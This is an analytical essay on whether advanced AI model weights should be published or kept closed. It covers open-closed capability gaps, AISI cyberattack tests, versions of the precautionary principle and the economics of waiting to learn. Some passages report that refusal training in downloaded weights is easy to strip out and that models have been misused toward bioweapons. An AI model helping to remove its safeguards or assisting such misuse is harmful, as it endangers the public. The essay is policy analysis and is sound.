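# Open versus closed release of advanced AI models and the precautionary principle

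## What is decided when an advanced model is released?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, so a developer with a newly trained model must decide who gets them. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. If it keeps the weights and offers access through its own service, or not at all, the model is closed.

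The precautionary principle, in its many versions, holds that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is proof of it. People have used the principle to defend keeping the most advanced models closed. Whether it supports doing so depends largely on what a developer gives up by publishing a model and what it keeps by waiting.

### Using a model and holding one

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so every request and answer passes through them. The developer can filter both, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and shut accounts down. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, found people using the model in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts,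 and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards.

Somebody who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer never sees the requests. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared models to helpers when he spoke to CBS News. He said that some companies control your dealings with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". That includes training it further on your own material, which changes the weights, and giving copies to other people.

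These freedoms are why people want open weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users can host the model privately, so that no data goes back to its maker. They can adapt it to a particular task, and they pay only for computing. The maker cannot change or discontinue a model that users rely on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

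Running a large model at home is difficult, though. The biggest open-weight models have around a trillion weights, or parameters. The documentation for one of them, Mistral Large 4, shows it running only on sets of eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running a slightly smaller model on two high-end desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. Anyone without such machines can rent the same model from a hosting company, and Meta names seven. A host can apply its own filters, but a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host or buy the hardware.

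### The range of access

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a range of release options. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, concedes that the two-way split is reductive and places the options on a spectrum.

At one end, only the developer uses the model. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased" in May 2026, although the company had announced it. A more open option is to give selected partners access. According to Zhang, Anthropic did this with its Mythos model because of concerns about the model's cybersecurity abilities. The French company Mistral gives a specialised variant of its largest model to chosen firms such as Orange Cyberdefense. More openly still, a developer can offer the model to customers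 generally, through a website or app, or through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the model. Developers sometimes take these steps in order, leaving time between them to observe the effects, which is called staged release.

The next option is to release downloadable weights, usually under a licence, and the terms vary a lot. Mistral lets anyone retrain Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but a company that wants to sell it as a service must buy a separate licence. Meta attaches "limited commercial terms" to its release. Epoch AI distinguishes unrestricted open weights from restricted-use and non-commercial ones. These terms do little to prevent misuse, because a licence gives the developer grounds to sue someone it can identify but no way to shut off that person's copy of the model.

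In the most open kind of release, which is rare, the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. The report does point to one project that published everything, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Journalists use "open source" more loosely, and the term causes confusion. The data and code matter a great deal for reproducing or auditing a model, but the weights are enough to misuse one, which is why Zhang treats publishing the weights as the critical step, rather than anything that happens later.

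### What a developer can take back

A developer can always make a model more open later. Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and put the weights online on 29 October, as it had promised. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through its own services in April 2026 and published an open-weight version in October. In the meantime, both developers could watch the model in use and could have decided not to release the weights.

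An open release cannot be reversed. Once others have downloaded the weights, every existing copy will keep working even if the developer deletes its download page, publishes an improved version or writes a stricter licence. With a closed model, a developer that discovers a problem can update its filters, cut off particular users, or shut the system down. AISI notes that after an open release "these options are lost permanently", and that for models with dangerous capabilities the result is a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse.

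The developer's inability to withdraw published weights is also one of their benefits. A hospital or ministry that builds on a downloaded model values it because the developer cannot take it away. No one has found a way to publish weights so that the developer can withdraw them from unreliable users while reliable users keep them.

The asymmetry is not total. Withdrawing a closed model stops further use, but it does not undo what people have already done with it or learned from it. A closed model also stays closed only as long as its weights stay secure. If a thief copies them, the result is close to an open release, even though nobody decided on one. Still, starting closed usually leaves a developer free to choose either option later, while starting open does not.

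The loss of control extends to safeguards against misuse. Some of these operate outside the model: filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. They work only when users reach the model through the developer, so they are not included with the weights. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet iXBT, Mistral tells customers who host Mistral Large 4 themselves that its API protections do not carry over automatically and that they must supply their own.

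Other safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. These are included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can alter them, and AISI judges that such training is often easy to reverse. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a counterpart from which someone has removed the refusals. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on standard tests, which it says is the highest rate among open models, but this figure applies to the model as Mistral released it. The refusals are still useful because most users never modify a model and many casual misusers would not bother, but they should offer little protection against a determined person. The same limit applies to the extra safety training Meta gave Muse Spark Open because of the risks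 peculiar to open weights.

How much harm a release causes depends on its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the things people can already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. Irreversibility alone does not show how much harm will follow.

### Who releases what in late 2026

At the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, Chinese laboratories generally publish their models' weights and American ones generally keep theirs private, though the number of exceptions grows every month.

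The leading Chinese open-weight developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. Among American developers, Anthropic keeps Claude closed, while OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed and publish the weights of smaller ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before its closed GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 150.

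Until recently Meta could be grouped with them. In August 2026 it published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. But on 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model to date. Two weeks later Mistral published the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. Mistral claims the top score among Western open-weight models on one widely used index, though its documentation puts Chinese open models ahead. By early December Amazon had presented its first open-weight model and Nvidia was planning to expand its Nemotron family, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, which relays a CNBC report.

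The most capable models have stayed closed throughout. A Mozilla snapshot of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, shows that the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

### How far apart they are

The gap between open and closed models matters because it is a head start, the time from when a capability first appears in a closed model to when it appears in one that anybody can download. Epoch AI measured this gap for general ability in May 2026, and AISI measured it for cyberattack skills in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, adds a cyber figure from October.

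| Measurement | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight model | Earlier figure from the same body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 months on average | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | 6 to 10 months for cyber overall (models of January to September 2025) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months | As above |
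| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability (Cyber ECI) | 6 to 7 months | None given |

Epoch measures the lag in general ability for each day between 1 January and 28 May. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled test results, and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the older record-holder in at least 5% of those recalculations. This threshold is generous to the open model. If Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag would grow from four months to six.

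Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. Its central score of 151.6 falls between those of two closed models, GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. But the three margins of error overlap heavily, so the scores don't rule out that Kimi matched Gemini 3 Pro or a later model.

The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the index omits some of the most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares private and public tests and concludes that the public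 ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions a possible bias in the other direction, since testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve degraded versions.

AISI tested a much narrower ability, hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which cover single skills such as finding a flaw in a program and range in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from February. In the longer tests, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. On one that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may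 stall when it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show how a model would do against a well-defended company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

The newest estimate, Epoch's six to seven months, is based on GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. It doesn't show that the gap is widening, because Epoch and AISI measure the gap differently. For cyber skills, four to seven months is a reasonable working range. For general ability, four months seems more likely to be too short than too long.

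These are averages over the recent past, and frontier capabilities do not improve at a steady rate. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Open-weight models would match them between August and November that year if the usual lag held, but AISI declined to predict that it would.

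## What does the precautionary principle ask for?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights before anybody knows how much harm the release would do. Environmental regulators faced the same difficulty long before, and the precautionary principle grew out of their failures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time researchers did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Germany adopted an early form of the principle in its environmental policy in the mid-1970s. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents contained widely differing versions of it.

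### Weak and strong wordings

One of the most quoted wordings of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protective measures.

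This modest rule removes only one excuse for doing nothing, so a government can still decline to act because the measure would cost too much or the damage would be slight.

In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a bolder version of the principle. Under the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement sets no limit on cost. The activity's proponent, rather than the public, bears the burden of proof. Whoever applies the principle must do so openly and democratically, involve the people affected, and examine all the alternatives, including no action.

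The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* says the participants wanted to move the burden of proof because they thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove which product had hurt them. On the more sensible reading, reversing the burden means that a company must show its product is safe to some agreed standard, where previously its opponents had to meet some agreed standard for proving harm. Critics sometimes take it to mean that the company must prove its product perfectly safe.

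Rules like Rio's are usually called weak, and rules like Wingspread's are called strong. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that strong rules cover more than serious or irreversible damage and reverse the burden of proof.

Neither text was written for AI, but the difference between them applies there too. Suppose a developer argues that it may publish its newest open-weight model because nobody has shown that such a model has caused a biological attack. A Rio-style rule would disallow that argument, but the developer could still publish for another reason, such as large benefits. A Wingspread-style rule would require the developer to produce evidence of safety, and would require some protective measure until it did. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, likewise interprets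 Rio to mean that uncertainty about accidents or deliberate misuse is no reason to ignore them, but that risky experiments might still go ahead.

### A rule with three blanks

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that all the wordings share one structure. A damage condition describes the harm that matters. A knowledge condition sets how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it. When both conditions hold, the rule prescribes a remedy. For a weights release, people could fill in the three parts in ways like these:

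| Part of the rule | Some ways to fill it in |
|---|---|
| Damage condition | Any misuse; serious harm to many people; a catastrophe that kills thousands |
| Knowledge condition | Nobody can rule the harm out; experts can describe a credible route to it; tests show uplift beyond what existing tools provide |
| Remedy | Test further before publishing; delay publication; withhold the weights for good |

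Even this short table yields 27 different rules. One requires a developer to withhold the weights permanently unless someone can rule out every kind of misuse, which would have stopped every open release so far. Another requires a developer to delay publication if tests show that the model gives people real help towards killing thousands, beyond what they can get elsewhere. Both rules are precautionary, so anyone who defends closed models by appeal to "the" precautionary principle could mean either, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

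The knowledge condition usually makes the biggest difference. Jeroen Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, observes that scholars who disagree about much else agree that the threat has to be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. That requirement can be interpreted broadly. The philosopher David Resnik requires only scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy with known cases, and he would count as plausible some threats that we think will almost certainly never happen. An example in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Daniel Steel's book of that name, has an even looser condition, which holds as long as nobody has proven beyond reasonable doubt that the technology does *not* cause the harm. This is another form of the reversed burden of proof, since the developer has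 to supply more evidence of safety when a rule requires less evidence of harm.

### Gardiner's worst-case rule

Maximin, a rule from decision theory, looks like the purest form of precaution. Under this rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. You need to rank the outcomes, but you don't need to know their probabilities.

Maximin is poor general advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, you choose the first option because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. You would choose it even if the favourable circumstances had a 99% probability, when the expected values would be 6.99 and 14.9. You would give up nearly eight points on average to avoid a small chance of ending up one point worse off.

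In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The threats they consider are realistic.

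Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks disputes about precaution on climate change are mostly about whether these conditions hold. Disputes about open weights look similar.

Nobody has a reliable probability that a given release will lead to a mass-casualty biological attack, so the condition about probabilities plausibly holds for that threat. It holds less well for cyberattacks, because AISI can measure how far models get through simulated networks, although those measurements don't yet give a probability of real damage. The condition that a threat be realistic has to be judged model by model, and a small model that can barely follow a laboratory protocol doesn't meet it.

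The condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to misapply, because it covers only outcomes that depend on whether the model is released. A biological attack is unacceptable whoever enables it, but if the attackers could have got the same help from an older open model, withholding the new one would not have prevented the attack. Applying the condition therefore requires knowing the marginal risk of release.

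The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because hospitals, ministries and safety researchers care quite a lot about what they can do with downloaded weights. Aldred (2013) relaxes the condition by allowing that some outcomes may be so bad that no gain could make up for them. But the cautious option still has to guarantee something, and keeping weights private guarantees rather little, since a thief may copy them or another laboratory may publish a comparable model within months. A developer acting alone can guarantee only that it will not publish the weights itself.

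Gardiner's rule therefore fits best when a developer is well ahead of every open model, has credible evidence of a catastrophic capability, and would lose little by keeping the weights private for now. Such cases can arise, but they support a much narrower rule than "advanced models should be closed".

How long the rule keeps applying also depends on why someone focuses on the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance. Ambiguity-averse people lack sharp probabilities and decide as if the true ones were unfavourable, while risk-avoiders count worse scenarios more heavily even when they know the probabilities. Better measurements of what models can do should gradually reassure the ambiguity-averse if the results are good, but a risk-avoider might still want the model weights kept private.

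### Worst outcome or greatest regret

Some scholars base precaution on a different rule, minimax regret. Your regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances. Under this rule, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer it because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Hansson (1997) prefers maximin, arguing that taking precautions means avoiding the worst cases.

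The two rules conflict in a situation that matters for open weights. The numbers below are invented and describe a developer who expects a competitor to publish a similar model soon, so withholding would prevent only a small part of the harm.

| | The capability leads to attacks | The capability is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | −100 | +10 |
| Withhold | −95 | 0 |

Under maximin the developer withholds, because −95 is better than −100. Under minimax regret it publishes, because publishing can leave it at most 5 points worse off than the better choice, while withholding can leave it 10 points worse off. If withholding prevented the attacks completely, the −95 would become 0, the greatest regret from publishing would rise to 100, and both rules would favour withholding.

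So two people who call themselves precautionary can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a release. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* makes the general point that if the name covers several conflicting rules, it's unclear what the principle demands.

### The charge of paralysis

Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. Sunstein accepts the weak version. People buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts without being certain of a fire or a crash, and he thinks regulators can reasonably act on a low risk too.

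*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the objection with climate policy. If governments fail to cut emissions, climate change will probably contribute to many deaths, so precaution requires cuts. But cuts might cause economic changes that leave many people worse off, so precaution also forbids them. In the same way, precaution forbids both publishing a model's weights, which might help attackers, and withholding them, which might deprive defenders of a useful tool.

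Sunstein then has to explain why so many people find the principle helpful. His answer is that they look at only some of the risks, for five psychological reasons:

- They mind losses more than they value equal gains.
- They assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention.
- They worry most about hazards that come easily to mind.
- They picture a bad outcome and neglect how unlikely it is.
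- They overlook the side effects of regulation.

At least some of these biases could distort a release decision. Most people can picture an AI-assisted attack more easily than a security flaw that a small team missed because it had no access to a good model. But a bias in how people use a rule doesn't show that the danger they fear is small.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel presents the criticism as a dilemma. Weak versions seem trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions seem incoherent because precautions bring risks of their own. Steel thinks Gardiner's rule avoids incoherence only by becoming trivial. When a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe, several decision rules recommend it, and real policy questions are rarely that easy.

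Steel also rejects several popular solutions. One is to ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold, but evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm may meet the same threshold. Another is to consider only the danger under discussion. Steel sees no justification for this, since it would let a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics against infection disregard antibiotic resistance.

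A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. Steel answers that regulating is itself an action, so the government would be causing any harm that results from a regulation. This answer works when the reply is used to defend a legal ban on open weights. It is less convincing when applied to a company's own decision, because keeping a model private is arguably not an action in the way that publishing it is. The reply might therefore support voluntary restraint but not a law.

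The weak version may be obvious, but governments have often failed to follow it. Steel examined past cases and found a pattern of long delays that led to serious harm. He also found that in supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had often regulated nothing, and the measures they did adopt were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. These cases come from health and the environment, so they support caution about AI only indirectly, but they do suggest that it is worth explicitly ruling out the argument that "nobody has proved harm yet".

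### Steel's proportionality

Steel himself answers the dilemma by keeping the three blanks adjustable but restricting how people may fill them in. He also sets an overarching requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The restriction on the blanks is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat, which he splits into two tests.

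The test he calls consistency applies the principle to the precaution itself. A version of the principle cannot justify a precaution that it also recommends against. For example, the rule "if a choice might possibly contribute to a catastrophe, don't make it" forbids publishing a powerful model. But it also forbids withholding the model, since that might possibly contribute to a catastrophe too, perhaps by slowing work on a defence, so the rule fails the test.

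Steel would then raise the knowledge condition. He fixes a safety target and looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives a consistent rule. The target might be that no release should substantially increase a novice's ability to make a biological weapon or otherwise raise the risk of a pandemic. It is too weak a standard to require only that nobody can rule out the harm, because nobody can rule out that withholding the weights would lead to a pandemic either. It may be enough that experts can describe a credible route to the harm, unless they can describe an equally credible route by which withholding the weights leads to a pandemic. In that case the standard has to rise again, perhaps to a measured increase in what novices can do. Applying the rule therefore includes looking at the risks on every side, as Sunstein demands.

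The other test, efficiency, is to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the first. A developer considering permanent closure has to compare it with a delay, access for selected partners, and publishing a smaller model. If a six-month delay would meet the safety target just as well, the developer can't justify permanent closure as a precaution, though it may have commercial reasons for it. Steel adds that comparing costs shouldn't become a pretext for endless postponement.

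Alan Randall (2011) adds that a good remedy both protects people and produces evidence about the threat. He would accept weaker evidence before using a remedy that we are likely to learn more from. This favours staged release over simply refusing to publish, as long as somebody studies the model between stages.

A weakness of Steel's tests is that they depend on how the damage condition defines harm. If the relevant harm is "misuse of published weights", withholding can never cause it, and the consistency test becomes trivial to pass. The tests are useful only if the definition covers the same kinds of harm from publishing and from withholding, so a rule that counts deaths from misuse must also count deaths that an open model would have prevented.

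### Peterson's incoherence argument

Martin Peterson (2006) makes a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proves that the principle contradicts other rules that reasonable choices ought to satisfy, but he doesn't claim that it contradicts itself.

One of his two theorems concerns a version of the principle with a tie clause, which says that if two acts are equally likely to lead to a fatal outcome, neither is preferable. Suppose two ways of releasing a model carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to produce a medical advance. The tie clause implies that we should be indifferent between them, which is absurd. A defender of precaution can drop the clause, so this theorem is only a limited objection to the principle.

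The other theorem has no tie clause. It concerns a rule that Peterson thinks every advocate of precaution must accept. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, we should prefer the safer act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the three conditions that conflict with it:

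- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, we don't prefer the other.
- **Total order:** we can rank all the acts, and the ranking is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if we shift some likelihood from a better nonfatal outcome to a worse one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

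The Archimedean condition causes the conflict. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble whose outcomes are worth +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a 25% chance. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse. Then moving ten points from −10 to −5 makes it exactly as good as it was at the start, with an average of zero. If only the −10 outcome is fatal, these changes lower the chance of a fatal outcome from 25% to 15%, so by the precautionary rule we should prefer the new gamble. But by the Archimedean condition, the two gambles are equally good. The formal proof takes more steps, but the conflict is roughly of this kind.

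Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its premises. The theorem applies only if the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, and some advocates think precaution matters most when nobody can. No one foresaw, for example, that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete the ozone layer. He also points out that Peterson's precautionary rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. His most important objection is to the Archimedean condition. Treating some outcomes as fatal was supposed to mean that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for them, so an advocate of precaution has no reason to accept a condition under which they can.

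In reply, Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, suggested that a similar theorem might cover values that people can't compare, which Boyer-Kassem doubted. Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since proved more general versions, in which the contradictions remain even if people can't compare some likelihoods or rank some outcomes. So refusing to compare values doesn't by itself rescue a precautionary rule for choosing between acts. Stewart also doubts that precaution has any interesting use unless someone can specify the relevant outcomes at least provisionally.

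The underlying disagreement about release is whether any benefit can justify a non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe. If no benefit can, a developer should probably not offer a dangerous model even through an API, because filters sometimes fail. If some benefits can, avoiding catastrophe no longer has absolute priority, and the developer has to decide how much risk they are worth. Regardless of what they say about precaution, most people who run or regulate AI companies seem to accept the second view in practice.

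Peterson's theorems don't apply to Rio-style rules, which exclude bad arguments without choosing between acts. He also thinks that precaution can guide what decision-makers believe. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes his proposal, which includes a preference for false positives over missed dangers and a requirement to consider all expert views. A developer following it would treat an ambiguous test result as a warning. Critics of such rules worry that discounting reassuring evidence will distort people's beliefs over time. The developer could limit this risk by treating the warning as a working assumption and dropping it if better tests find no danger.

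### The proactionary principle

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, wrote the proactionary principle in opposition to the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. He argues that the most important innovations were neither obvious nor well understood when people invented them, so a regulator who acts early may prevent benefits that nobody can yet foresee. Under his principle, regulators should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, take into account the opportunities lost through a restriction, and keep their measures proportionate to the size and probability of the harm. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.

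Steel could accept much of this, including proportionality and the attention to costs. His main disagreement with More is about what to do when evidence is missing, since under More's principle the innovation goes ahead. That is a good default when people can try something, see what goes wrong and correct it, but a worse one for published weights, which nobody can recall. More's principle also has less to do with a company's own choice than with the law, because a developer that keeps its weights private doesn't stop anyone else from building and publishing a model, whereas a government that bans publication does.

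### What each version needs to know

Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that forbids every choice with a possible harm. Parts of the Wingspread statement, such as the duty to examine alternatives and the reversed burden of proof, are still workable if someone sets a standard of proof that a developer could meet. The other versions can still be used within limits, and they need different information.

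| Version | What it can do in a release decision | What the decision-maker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution (Rio) | Exclude "there is no proof yet" as a reason for doing nothing | Whether the threat is realistic and serious, and whether the measure is worth its cost |
| Gardiner's maximin | Justify the option with the least bad worst case | What withholding guarantees, and how much users would lose |
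| Minimax regret | Weigh lost benefits against possible harm | Numerical values for the outcomes under each choice |
| Steel's proportionality | Select the least costly precaution that meets a safety target | The evidence of harm from publishing and from withholding, and how well each precaution works |
| Peterson's rule for beliefs | Treat ambiguous test results as warnings | What the tests found, and where experts disagree |

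None of these requires a precise probability of catastrophe, which nobody has. But to justify withholding a particular model, a rule does need some estimate of how much harm withholding it would prevent. Tests of the model alone can't supply that estimate, because it also depends on what people can already download and what other laboratories will publish next.

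## When does the prospect of learning more justify waiting?

A developer that keeps its weights private for now can reconsider next year, when it may know much more about what the model can do and what its rivals have published. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly those about forests and pollution, and have worked out fairly precisely when the chance to learn is a reason to wait.

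### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea that the prospect of learning more can justify waiting goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Building rules out preserving the land later, while preserving it leaves both choices open. A planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages will therefore build too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average result.

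Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Suppose the planner leaves the land alone in the first period and then learns what developing it (D) and preserving it (V) would be worth in the second. The planner will pick whichever is larger. Seen from today, the second period is worth E[max(D, V)], the average of the better option. A planner who expects to learn nothing must choose on the averages alone and gets only max(E[D], E[V]). The first amount is never smaller than the second:

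E[max(D, V)] ≥ max(E[D], E[V])

For example, suppose D is certain to be 5 and V is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A planner who doesn't know V averages 5 either way. One who knows V before choosing gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, for an average of 7.5. The difference of 2.5 is the option value of waiting, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored it and used the averages.

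The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a real prospect of learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance. It also reports that economists have rarely measured the value of waiting to learn more. In one study of forests in Costa Rica, this value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries.

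### A model that may be dangerous

An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Suppose a developer has a new model that is dangerous with probability p. In each of two periods of, say, a year, the model brings benefits worth 10 if it is open and 4 if it is closed. If the developer opens a dangerous model, misuse causes a one-time loss of 300. Keeping the model closed for the first period reveals whether it is dangerous. The benefits and losses are totals for everyone, and the developer is risk-neutral.

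If the developer waits, it gets 4 in the first period. In the second it gets 10 if the model proves safe and 4 if it doesn't. The expected total is 4 + 10(1 − p) + 4p, or 14 − 6p.

| Choice | Average value | If p = 1% | If p = 3% | If p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 20 − 300p | 17 | 11 | −10 |
| Stay closed throughout | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 14 − 6p | 13.9 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

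If the developer can't learn anything more, it has to choose between opening now and staying closed, and it should withhold the weights when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 4%. If it can learn more, it should withhold them for the first period when p is above about 2%. The prospect of learning roughly halves this threshold because waiting lowers the payoff by only 6 if the model is safe and raises it by 288 if the model is dangerous.

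At 3%, the developer withholds a model that it thinks is almost certainly safe, and it will very probably publish the weights a year later. On the same numbers, keeping the weights private permanently is worth less than publishing them now.

At 3%, waiting beats opening now by 2.8. A developer that stayed closed for the first year and learned nothing would end up with 8, and learning adds 5.8 to that. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the net value of preserving (here 2.8) from the value of learning if you have already chosen to preserve (5.8). Only the 2.8 is a reason to wait. Using the 5.8 would overstate the gain, because it leaves out part of what the developer loses by staying closed for the year.

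The assumption that a closed year reveals the truth is also optimistic, since it may do so only some of the time. In that case, at a 3% risk, the developer should wait only if the chance of finding out is above about 52%. If waiting teaches nothing, the developer should publish at once. If it waits, it will know no more in the second year, and only one year of extra benefits will remain to set against a possible loss of 300. The cut-off for opening is then 2%, so the developer will stay closed again, and a delay meant to be temporary will become permanent without any new reason for it.

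The developer therefore needs a plan for learning. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. Waiting keeps a company's options open, but the company has to run a pilot, at some cost, to learn how AI would work in its own organisation. A developer's equivalent would be to test the model, give outside researchers access, or offer a closed version and study how people use it. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that a delay counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later and a meaningful decision left to make.

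### When a rival may publish first

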